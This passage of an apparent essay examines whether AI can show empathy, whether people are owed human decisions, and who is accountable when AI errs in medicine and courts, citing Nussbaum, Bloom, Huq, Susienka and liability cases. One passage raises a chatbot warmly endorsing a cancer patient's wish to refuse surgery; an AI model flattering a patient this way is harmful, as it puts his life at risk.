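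Studies link a doctor's perceived empathy to fuller patient histories, greater trust, and better coping after a cancer diagnosis. Trust matters because patients fail to follow about half of all medical recommendations.

They say AI can only apply rules or inferences about patients in general to the one in front of it. It might give the same response as an empathetic doctor, but only by accident, because it has no intention to help that would direct its attention. They compare AI that has only cognitive empathy to a psychopath, who may read emotions very well and use them to manipulate people. Their argument depends on the doctor attending to the patient and on her motive for doing so, and doesn't require her to have any particular inner sensation.

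The natural reply is that attention can be tested by its results. If a system followed up the patient's anxious remark in 95 consultations out of 100, its training would have made it reliable, much as a doctor's training does, whatever was going on inside it. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that medicine usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring AI to feel something as well would therefore set a stricter standard than medicine normally sets for doctors.

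This reply answers the charge of accident but not the whole argument. A doctor who wants to help will keep trying in a situation nobody foresaw, whereas a test covers only the situations its designers thought of. This limit is a good reason to test AI widely and monitor it in use, but it doesn't show that AI must fail.

The benefits that Montemayor and colleagues cite also depend on what patients perceive, so a bored doctor who hides it well might produce all of them. This only partly helps the case for AI, because patients who know they are talking to AI may not believe that anyone cares, as Rubin and colleagues found. Montemayor and colleagues regard hiding the use of AI from patients as deception. Their best argument may therefore be that AI cannot be honest with patients and still make them feel cared for in the way that benefits them.

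That is a claim about patients, and researchers could test it by telling people truthfully whether they were talking to a doctor or to AI, then comparing what they disclosed and whether they took their medicine. None of the studies above did this. In the AMIE study, two patients who had booked appointments about one thing revealed while talking to the AI that they wanted to discuss something else. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Two patients are weak evidence, and a doctor was watching, but some patients evidently will raise a sensitive subject with AI.

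#### The patient who refuses surgery

The man with bowel cancer has the right to refuse the operation if he understands what he is refusing. His doctor has to decide whether he understands, what to recommend, and whether to raise the subject again. To do this well, she has to find out about his father and the anaesthetic.

A decision-maker doesn't need to share the terror of the person she is talking to, and sharing it might tempt her to drop the subject to spare them both. *Is empathy overrated?* (Bloom, 2017) makes a similar point about parents. Taking a child to be vaccinated means upsetting the child for their own good, and a parent who absorbs too much of that distress will find it harder to do.

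AI can make the same mistake without feeling anything. *In praise of empathic AI*, which Bloom later wrote with three colleagues, praises AI for expressing empathy reliably and impartially, but raises the concern that it is too accommodating. If a chatbot warmly supported the man's wish to leave the cancer alone, he could die as a result.

Someone else could supply most of the empathy this decision needs. A nurse might sit with him for twenty minutes, hear about his father, and suggest that he meet the anaesthetist. The doctor or AI system making the recommendation then needs to know what she learned and take it seriously. The arrangement fails if she writes only "patient anxious" in her note.

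### Mercy and favouritism in sentencing

Martha Nussbaum makes the best-known philosophical case for empathy in law. Her *Equity and Mercy* (1993) contrasts two ideas of justice. In the older one, a wrong upsets a balance and a matching penalty restores it, whoever the offender is. In the other, the judge follows the offender's life as a reader follows a character in a novel, seeing how circumstances and weaknesses led him to the crime. He is still guilty, but the judge will often choose a milder punishment because she sees how hard it would have been for him to do better.

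*Poetic Justice*, a review in the London Review of Books of a later book by Nussbaum, reports her view that sympathy is necessary for equitable treatment in court. She thinks judges know too little about the lives of the people before them, and that reading novels would help.

Bloom objects that empathy works like a spotlight. We feel it most easily for people who are close to us, similar to us or attractive, and for only one or two at a time. In 1987 Willie Horton, a convicted murderer on temporary release from a Massachusetts prison, raped a woman and attacked her fiancé. The case discredited the release programme. Yet Bloom cites a report that reoffending had fallen since the programme began, and that prisoners released temporarily reoffended less than others. People felt for Horton's victims but could not feel for anyone who had escaped attack because of the programme. The figures are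 weaker evidence than Bloom suggests, since prisons presumably released the men they thought safest, but his point about who gets our empathy doesn't depend on them.

Nussbaum and Bloom disagree less than this suggests. Alpha Omega Alpha's *Against Empathy* (2017), a doctor's review of the book Bloom's article comes from, points out that he objects to emotional empathy, not the cognitive kind that medicine relies on. Bloom also approves of compassion, which he thinks can reach more people because it doesn't require us to feel what each of them feels. Nussbaum mainly wants judges to understand a person's life in detail. She and Bloom differ over whether a judge can do that without being moved by it.

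#### The offender who pleads hardship

Suppose a 23-year-old burglar asks the judge to spare him prison because his small daughter has nobody else. He speaks well and weeps, and the girl is in the courtroom. The next defendant committed the same crime and also has a daughter who depends on him, but he mumbles, and his lawyer met him ten minutes ago.

If the judge goes by what she feels, the first man will probably get the lighter sentence. This is the favouritism that Bloom describes, and the woman whose house was burgled may suffer from it too if she isn't in court. AI disregarded sympathy in the war-crimes experiments, which would be some protection against this favouritism. But the second man needs what Nussbaum recommends, because a court can't take his daughter into account unless somebody wonders about his life and asks whether he has children. An AI system that treated both men identically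 on the papers would still fail him if they didn't mention his daughter.

A probation officer can find out about the girl, just as the nurse found out about the anaesthetic. But the judge still has to weigh what prison would do to her against what the burglary did to the victim, and nobody can do that well without understanding how bad each is. So sentencing needs a decision-maker with empathy, at least in the performance sense. The models that Katz and Zamir tested did badly at the closely related task of balancing law and justice. The example doesn't show that the judge must also feel the girl's distress, though a judge who feels it may be quicker to ask about the second man's family. Whether the offender's dignity requires a human judge is a separate question.

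### Which decisions need an empathetic decision-maker

Decisions differ mainly in how far their right answer depends on what something would be like for a particular person.

| Decision | What the decision-maker must understand | What someone else can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a blood-pressure drug | The patient's symptoms and side effects | Reassurance, if she wants it |
| Checking whether a landlord met a deadline | The dates, unless she pleads hardship | A kind explanation |
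| Recommending a prostate cancer treatment | Which side effects the patient could live with | A conversation that draws this out |
| Responding to a fearful refusal | What the patient is afraid of | Time, comfort and a report of what he said |
| Sentencing a burglar | How severely each option would affect him, his daughter and the victim | Enquiries into their lives |
| Choosing what to say next in psychotherapy | What the patient feels at that moment | Very little |

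In the first two cases, empathy can come entirely from someone else in the process, or from nobody if the person doesn't want it. In the next three, the decision-maker needs cognitive empathy and has to give proper weight to what it reveals, while other people can do much of the listening and comforting.

AI could even do some of the comforting. Howcroft and colleagues propose that clinicians write the medical content and AI then improve the message's tone. People usually assume the reverse, that AI will supply the facts and humans the warmth.

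Psychotherapy is different because the conversation is itself the treatment. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) identifies therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness as two areas where feeling cared for is associated with better health, and where many people think the patient must believe the carer's concern is real. This is the strongest case for requiring a human who actually cares, but it may not hold for every patient. In two of the four studies by Wenger and colleagues, including the one about participants' own lives, about a quarter of people chose AI most of the time.

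## Whether people are owed a decision by another person

Suppose an AI system gave the 23-year-old burglar the same sentence that a wise and empathetic judge would have chosen, for the same reasons. Some philosophers and lawyers think the system would still wrong him, because he has a right to have another person decide his sentence. Making AI more accurate wouldn't resolve this objection, because it applies even when the decision is correct.

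Three cases help show how far the objection reaches. A driver gets a $60 fine after a camera records her car in a 30-minute bay for 50 minutes. Two separated parents each want their eight-year-old son to live with them. A 55-year-old woman has a routine mammogram, and a radiologist or an AI system has to check it for signs of cancer.

### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be open to the same judgement themselves. They call this role-reversibility. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

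1. In a democracy, judging people is legitimate when it is a form of self-rule, in which citizens hold one another to laws they share.
2. It is self-rule only if those who judge could one day face judgement in the same way.
3. AI cannot face trial or punishment.
4. So an AI system's verdict lacks this legitimacy, even when it is correct.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors who convict a burglar live under the law they have just applied, so they have reason to think "there but for the grace of God". They accept that juries did not arise for this reason, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson count it among the best reasons to keep them. The argument covers only the final judgement, so in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?* Henderson can imagine a criminal justice system with robot prosecutors and defence lawyers, as long as a human judge or jury decides.

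The second premise is open to doubt because human judges rarely share the lives of the people they judge. A well-paid judge with a house in the suburbs could face a burglary charge, but she has little reason to expect one. A judge who orders a foreigner's deportation normally couldn't be deported even in theory, because she is a citizen. If her order is legitimate, judges don't always need to be open to the same judgement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that human courts only sometimes fall short of the ideal, whereas AI always would. That is fair, but it makes role-reversibility one of several virtues of a court, and a court could have too little of it and still be worth having.

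Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a different reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, although he opposes AI judges on other grounds. He argues that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end might be restraint, since people have a reason not to make harsh rules that they could suffer under. Citizens who voted on an AI judge's instructions would have the same reason, because they would live under its verdicts. But voters tend to picture other people as defendants, and they never have to look at the defendant as a juror does.

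### Bearing the weight of the decision

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), locates the wrong in the relationship between the people involved:

1. Judges and doctors have duties to particular people because of their roles.
2. When a decision could change someone's life, these duties include "recognition respect", the respect that everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent.
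3. Recognition respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision, by endorsing it as her own while aware of what it will mean for that person.
4. AI cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
5. So a judge or doctor who hands over such a decision fails to respect the person it concerns, even if the decision is correct.

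This would also rule out some supporting roles for AI. A judge who reads out a sentence that AI proposed, without adopting it as her own decision, has only reported it. Susienka doubts that a human with the power to override AI would often use that power, so a human signature on AI's decision wouldn't satisfy her.

Susienka thinks that handing decisions to AI degrades the decision-makers too. People who have to apply a law to someone in front of them keep asking whether it is a good law. In the 1850s, some Americans refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. A system built to apply the law accurately would have sent the escaped people back. Susienka fears that citizens who leave such decisions to AI will stop feeling responsible for their society and lose the ability to judge for themselves. She offers little direct evidence for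 this prediction. AI could also have the opposite effect, since judges with fewer routine cases might have more time to think about the law.

Her third premise is demanding for humans too. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) points out that it can be humiliating to appear before an official who sorts people rapidly, airs their faults in public and may simply dislike them. Huq thinks an impersonal machine may sometimes protect dignity better. Susienka could answer that a bored judge neglects a duty that AI doesn't have. That gives the defendant grounds for complaint, but no more respect than AI would have given him. Her argument is therefore most persuasive where people have a realistic chance of being heard by an attentive human, and weaker in a court that gives each case four minutes.

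### Being considered as an individual

A more familiar complaint is that AI treats people as statistics. On this view, respecting a person requires judging her on her own conduct and circumstances. AI relies on patterns in data about other people, so it treats her as one of a group even when it reaches the right answer. Susienka writes that a person deserves a judgement about her own case, not "a report about people like me". Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions tend to rely on quantifiable information and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision.

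Susienka overstates the point when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If an operation cures 90% of people with a patient's kind of cancer, that is an excellent reason for him to have it. Doctors and judges routinely generalise from earlier cases when they draw on experience. Huq adds that a machine can consider individual evidence, and that a human may ignore it.

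Huq does find one good use for the distinction, in an example that draws on the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because it looks blue to her. Both have good grounds, but only the friend's belief depends on the colour of the screen at that moment. If they turn out to be wrong, the friend may have a problem with her eyesight, while the owner was just unlucky.

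The same distinction applies to the parking fine. A photograph of the driver's car is like the friend's glance. Suppose the city instead fined everyone who used that bay on a Friday, because 95% of them overstay. Most of the fines would be correct, but they would be unfair, and drivers would have no reason to leave on time. The fines would be just as unfair if a human warden issued them, so the objection is to the kind of evidence, and a court can bar both humans and AI from using it. Huq sees nothing wrong with using data about other people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court.

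An LLM learns from other people's cases, but it can still examine the messages and photographs in the case it is deciding. The experiments on law and justice suggest that it may miss or misjudge something important. That is a failure of judgement in the performance sense, which better AI could correct.

### A right to a better machine

Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy and the chance to give reasons, and finds none of them sufficient. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Under this right, the system's confidence must match its accuracy, it must respect due process, privacy and equality, and people should be able to enforce these requirements in court.

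One of Huq's test cases is Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. But Huq points out that people the system had rightly refused, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, would appeal too, and might talk an official into reversing a correct decision. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives a similar example about exam grades. If most appeals come from wealthy parents contesting grades their children deserved, the appeals could add more errors than they remove.

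Huq would therefore put effort into testing and repairing the whole system. That may prevent more mistakes in the long run, but it does little for Taylor, who needs somewhere to live now. A narrower right would help her at less risk. It would let her demand that someone correct a false record, but not that they reconsider everything else.

Huq's proposal also doesn't fully answer the first two arguments, since better calibration only makes decisions more accurate and even-handed. In a footnote, he admits that he cannot fully answer the claim that a legitimate state must let people take part personally in its legal processes. His proposal excludes decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments," along with many matters that now go to trial. Susienka mistakenly cites Huq as a supporter of a right to a human decision, but the two might well agree about the custody dispute.

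### The fine, the child and the scan

The three arguments give quite different results in the three cases:

| Case | Role-reversibility | Bearing the moral weight | Individual consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Applies in principle, since the state is judging a citizen | Hardly applies, because little is at stake | The photograph is enough, unless the driver has an excuse |
| Custody dispute | Applies to the parents, less clearly to the boy | Applies strongly | Applies strongly, because general facts about children settle very little |
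| Mammogram reading | Does not apply, because nobody is judging the woman | Applies to telling her the result, hardly to reading the scan | Her own scan, and earlier ones for comparison, are enough |

Parking fines are a difficult case for role-reversibility. If only someone who could be fined may impose a fine, automatic fines are illegitimate, yet few drivers would feel better knowing that whoever fined them could be fined too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could limit the argument to serious criminal charges, but they would then need to explain why seriousness matters, and Susienka's account of moral weight explains that better than theirs does. A driver who overstayed because she was helping an injured cyclist needs her excuse to be considered, but it is less clear that a human must consider it.

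High stakes alone do not mean that someone is owed a decision by another person. A missed tumour on a mammogram could kill a woman, so the reading matters at least as much to her as a custody decision does to parents. But she probably never meets the radiologist, and gains nothing if he feels the gravity of reading her scan. She needs the reader who finds the most cancers with the fewest false alarms. A human matters more once the scan shows a tumour, because someone then has to tell her and help her decide what to do.

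The custody dispute requires somebody to judge how each parent has behaved and what kind of childhood would be good for the boy, which no scan can show, and one parent will have to accept losing. The first two arguments are both strong here. A judge who has been a child, and who may be a parent, takes responsibility for telling a father that his son will live elsewhere. Even a better prediction of the boy's school results and happiness would not replace this experience and responsibility.

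### What people say they want

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether Americans think a machine's decision is less fair. In their first experiment, 1,710 people each read one story about a man called John Smith. He wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, described in both cases as highly competent.

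Some versions gave John a hearing. When an algorithm was the decision-maker, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The researchers also varied whether anyone could follow the decision-maker's reasoning step by step or it was too complex to describe simply.

People rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing and reasoning that people could follow each added about 0.3 points to fairness ratings.

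A hearing and clear reasoning helped human judges about as much as they helped AI, so the gap remained when both followed the same procedure. It closed only when AI offered both and the human offered neither. That situation could become common, because AI could hear everyone who wanted to speak, while many human officials lack the time for hearings and decide from written documents.

The gap was not significantly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera. If most people shared Susienka's concern about life-changing decisions, we would expect a clear difference, though the first experiment may have been too small to detect one. When Chen and colleagues explored the reasons for the gap, people's doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of it than any belief that it couldn't understand John or let him have his say. If so, most people object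 more to how well algorithms work now than to ever letting them decide. But the participants were judging a stranger's case, in 2020 and 2021, before most of them had talked to an LLM.

Patients also worry that AI will overlook what is special about their own case. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with about 26% when a computer would. In further experiments, they traced much of this reluctance to that worry, which they call uniqueness neglect. The reluctance was stronger in people who thought of themselves as unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when AI only supported a doctor's decision.

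Patients seem to share the concern about individual consideration, but describing the care as personalised was enough to remove it. That is a little worrying, because a hospital could reassure patients by calling their care "personalised" without improving it.

More recent evidence also suggests that people can want a human for reasons other than quality. In the 2026 experiments on empathy, most participants chose a human's response even though they rated AI's responses higher. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, residents pressured the city to do so, and the people who then made the decisions found defective pipes far less often than the tool had.

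People don't always prefer human decision-makers, however. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. She takes this as a sign of how little people trust one another and their institutions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade, and that people may eventually demand decisions by AI. A preference that fades as people get used to AI is poor evidence of a moral right to a human decision, although such a right, if it exists, would not disappear when people stopped asking for one.

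### Choosing the machine

Some people would choose AI even where these arguments are strongest. A man whose local magistrates have always treated people like him with contempt might prefer an AI judge. Susienka accepts this and would not stop people from choosing AI judges. It would be odd to refuse him one out of respect for him, since respecting people includes respecting their choices.

Consent is simplest in medicine, where the patient is often the only person the decision directly affects. If the woman having the mammogram prefers an AI reading and knows how its accuracy compares with a radiologist's, it is hard to see how using the AI wrongs her. In a civil court, both sides would have to agree. In the custody dispute, even their agreement is not enough, because the boy has the most at stake and is too young to consent.

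If role-reversibility is part of democratic self-rule, it belongs partly to the public, and a criminal defendant can't give it up alone. American law already treats juries somewhat like this. A defendant in federal court can do without a jury only if both the prosecution and the judge agree. But defendants can give up the whole trial by pleading guilty, and most of those convicted do. Since the law allows that, it is hard to argue that a trial before AI would be too great a sacrifice.

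People also need a real choice between an AI and a human judge. A tenant who can have an AI judgment tomorrow or a human one in eighteen months may pick AI only because her rent is due. Her consent would mean more if a human judge were available within a reasonable time at the same price.

### Why better performance would not be enough

If role-reversibility is sound, it is a reason never to accept AI judges, rather than to wait until AI is good enough, because an AI judge could be right in every case and still be unable to stand trial. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson name one condition for accepting robot judges, which is that the legal system must also have robot defendants. Letting prosecutors charge a chatbot wouldn't satisfy the spirit of this condition, because a system with nothing to lose has no reason to think "there but for the grace of God". To meet it, AI would need a different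 place in society, and perhaps interests of its own.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. This is more plausible if mercy has to come from someone who might one day need it, because software could easily give someone a lighter sentence than they deserve. Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a society might still want to keep mercy possible.

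Susienka is less firm that AI should never make these decisions. She says that AI currently lacks self-reflection and that we have good reason to doubt it will acquire it soon. But she adds that even AI that could bear the moral weight would lack the obligations people have to one another. Greater accuracy would not answer either objection. AI that weighed all the relevant facts of a case would, however, answer most of the argument from individual consideration. Solove and Matsumi write that algorithms are "not yet" ready for the moral side of such decisions and may never be.

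A permanent reason against AI judges could still be outweighed. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, despite the moral loss. Suppose human courts convicted three innocent defendants in every hundred and AI convicted one. Keeping human judges would then send two more innocent people to prison in every hundred. Anyone who would still keep them has to explain, including to those two people, why having a human decide justifies the extra wrongful convictions.

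## Who answers for the decision and explains it

When a human judge convicts an innocent person or a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, people expect someone to be accountable. Many who would keep AI in a supporting role say AI cannot be accountable. But accountability includes at least four things, and AI can supply some of them better than others.

Suppose the 58-year-old woman who needs a lisinopril refill has recently started spironolactone, a water pill that another doctor prescribed. Both drugs raise blood potassium, and too much can stop the heart. An AI system asks what else she takes, and she answers "a water pill". The system treats this as one of the more common kinds, which lower potassium, and renews her lisinopril for 90 days. Three weeks later she collapses and spends nine days in hospital.

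| What she may want | What AI can supply | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the renewal | An explanation in plain words | Someone to check that the explanation is true |
| An appeal, so that the renewal stops | A second look, perhaps by a different model | An institution that hears the appeal and enforces the result |
| Compensation | Nothing, because it owns nothing | A company, an insurer or the state |
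| Someone to blame | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | A person who did something wrong |

Only blame clearly needs a person. People do blame companies, but mostly for what the people running them chose to do.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates the explanations that people owe each other from those that public bodies owe citizens, and adds a duty to prevent harm. Engineers who think only about a system's technical benefits may neglect that duty long before any patient is hurt.

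### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may deserve the blame comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004), in which Matthias argued that our usual ways of assigning responsibility don't work for machines that learn. We hold people responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect, so she answers for how she uses it, and the manufacturer answers for faults. A learning machine also acts on experience that its manufacturer never saw, and its operator can't predict what it will do. Matthias thought that blaming either of them would be unjust and that society would not give up such machines.

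One of his examples was a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies. Its designers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If it diagnoses a healthy man with cancer, the designers can fairly reply that they chose the less dangerous error. A pathologist could check every result and take responsibility for it, but the system was meant for places that have no pathologist.

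Part of this argument fits today's LLMs poorly. Matthias was most worried about machines that keep learning while in use, whereas most LLMs keep the same internal numbers until the developer updates them. A developer can therefore test the exact version that patients will encounter, but still can't foresee every answer.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) rejects the premise about control. A driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He can't control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a clinic that lets AI renew prescriptions knows that some renewals will be wrong, even if it can't tell which. This is a good reply when the kind of harm is foreseeable, as with drug interactions. The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain when the harm is not foreseeable.

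The comparison also makes blame look easier to assign than it is. Most people would blame the driver because he took a risk he could have avoided. But if the clinic's system makes fewer mistakes than its doctors did, the clinic was probably right to choose it, and it is odd to blame someone for a good decision that turned out badly.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened, even if all he can truthfully say is "I did my best, but I failed".

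On this view, AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. The engineers, the testers, the clinic's manager and the supervising doctor might all owe the woman an answer. That would give her reasons and perhaps an apology, but no one to blame, since Kiener's driver is blameless. In practice, each of them can also refer her to the others. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is either this older "problem of many hands" or the question of whether groups can be responsible.

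One remedy is for someone to accept responsibility beforehand. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener considers whether people could take responsibility for AI's harms simply by saying so. A clinic's medical director, for example, might announce that she will answer for every renewal. Patients would at least know whom to ask, though the announcement can't make her guilty of anything.

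A gap in blame may also matter less than Matthias feared. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that blame serves partly to prevent the harm from happening again, and a programmer can often do that by repairing the system. Blame also affirms that the victim matters, but other things, such as a funeral, can do that too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn, however, that people who can always escape blame have less reason to make a system safe, which is a fair objection to relying on repairs.

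### When the nearest human takes the blame

People usually find someone to blame, but Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it is often the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers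 had put off repairing a pipe that had been clogging for weeks.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works.

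If a doctor approves two hundred AI prescription renewals an hour and one of them injures a patient, her signature makes her the obvious person to blame, even though her employer decided how many she had to approve. A rule that a human must always sign can therefore protect the company better than it protects the patient.

Juries may make this worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. They tended to judge the radiologist more harshly if AI had found it. According to Penn State, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if AI had made the same mistake, or if they were told how often the AI was wrong.

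These were invented cases, and real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. But a radiologist who believes the results has a reason to agree with the AI even when she thinks it is mistaken, because she is safer if they are both wrong than if she is wrong alone. A later experiment by the same researchers suggests that reading the scan twice could help protect her. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

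Utah partly removes this crumple zone by protecting doctors who are only the named prescriber. This is fair to the doctors, but it means the state can discipline nobody for a mistake, even though the patient's label carries a doctor's name.

### Who pays for one wrong prescription

Suppose the woman's clinic bought its AI system from a developer, and a state agency allowed the clinic to use it. She has a $60,000 hospital bill.

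In the United States, if the AI only recommended the renewal and the doctor approved it, her easiest case is against the doctor. She would have to show that a competent doctor would have asked which water pill she was taking, and that asking would have prevented the injury. If the renewal went out without any doctor seeing it, the doctor can argue that he never treated her. She would then have to show that he wrote a careless protocol or supervised the system badly.

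Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the clinic would be liable for the doctor's mistake. But the law doesn't treat AI as an employee. If no member of staff was negligent, the patient would probably have to prove that the clinic was careless in choosing the system or in monitoring it.

Her claim against the developer is less certain. American law can make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, but it developed around physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot. In a lawyer's suit over AI-generated errors, a New York judge declined to hear the product claims against OpenAI and so did not decide whether software counts, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's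 AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026). If a court did treat the renewal system as a product, she would usually have to describe a safer design, which would be easy here because the system could have asked for the pill's name.

Suing the agency would almost certainly fail. Utah, for example, keeps its immunity from claims over permits, licences and similar approvals.

A patient in the European Union would have a better case against the developer. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. The patient has to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order the developer to disclose evidence.

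When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The directive therefore addresses the financial side of Matthias's problem by making the developer pay for harm it could not control. Developers are exempt if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may limit this exemption. Claims against the clinic and the doctor still depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

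#### Insurance and compensation without fault

Matthias noted that societies already use insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering its AI. Insurance makes it more likely that there is money to pay a patient's claim, but she normally still has to prove it. An insurer that expects to lose money on a dangerous system will also charge more to cover it or refuse to cover it.

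A no-fault scheme would compensate injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was negligent. Since 1988 the United States has run one for people injured by certain vaccines, which it funds with a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. New Zealand covers injuries from medical treatment in general, but in return patients mostly give up the right to sue for compensation.

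A similar fund for AI prescriptions might be cheap. If one renewal in 100,000 caused harm costing $200,000, a levy of $2 on each renewal would pay for it. The main drawback of replacing lawsuits with a fund is that lawsuits also force companies to hand over documents, and fear of being sued encourages care. A levy that rose with a developer's record of injuries would restore some of the incentive to be careful, and the scheme could require developers to report what went wrong. The woman would receive her $60,000 but might still not learn why she nearly died, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would object that changing liability law leaves moral responsibility untouched.

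### A judge accused of letting AI decide

American judges are personally liable for much less than doctors are. In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada applied this limited liability to a claim about AI use in *Phillips v. Parlade*. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, state family court judge Mari Parlade had rejected five of T. Matthew Phillips's motions together because they lacked a phrase that local rules require. Phillips said the phrase was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that AI had searched for the phrase in capitals and that Parlade had never checked, and he sued her.

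Judges in the United States are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously. Phillips argued that a ruling made wholly by AI is not a judicial act. The court briefly rejected this argument in an order quoted in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026): "Issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function". It added that the dispute concerned a case before Parlade and that nobody claimed the events happened outside her chambers. On this reasoning, immunity depends on the kind of act, regardless of whether a person or an AI made the decision.

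The ruling is a weak precedent because it binds no other court and Phillips cited no authority for part of his argument. In an earlier order in the case, *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted at least ten federal suits Phillips had brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts. The court did not find that Parlade had used AI, and a tired clerk could have made the same mistake about the capitals. The court also did not decide whether judges may delegate rulings to AI, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out.

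Even so, the case weakens the common objection that nobody could sue an AI judge. In the United States, a wronged litigant can't get damages from a human judge either. He can appeal, and other people may discipline the judge or remove her from office. An AI judge's rulings could be open to appeal too, and a court could stop using the system. But the system would feel no shame and lose no salary, so it would lack the standing sense of accountability.

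In 2025, two federal judges withdrew opinions containing citations that AI had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. After the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to them, both judges explained in letters what had gone wrong. Under the courts' interim guidance, judges should not delegate deciding cases to AI and are accountable for all work done with its help. These judges were not in a moral crumple zone, because anyone in their chambers could have looked up the citations.

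### Whether the reasons are the real ones

Litigants can't sue the judge, so they rely heavily on her reasons, which give them something to appeal against. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a case in which part of the reasoning was secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after police connected his car with a shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him a high risk. The company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not see how the tool weighed his answers.

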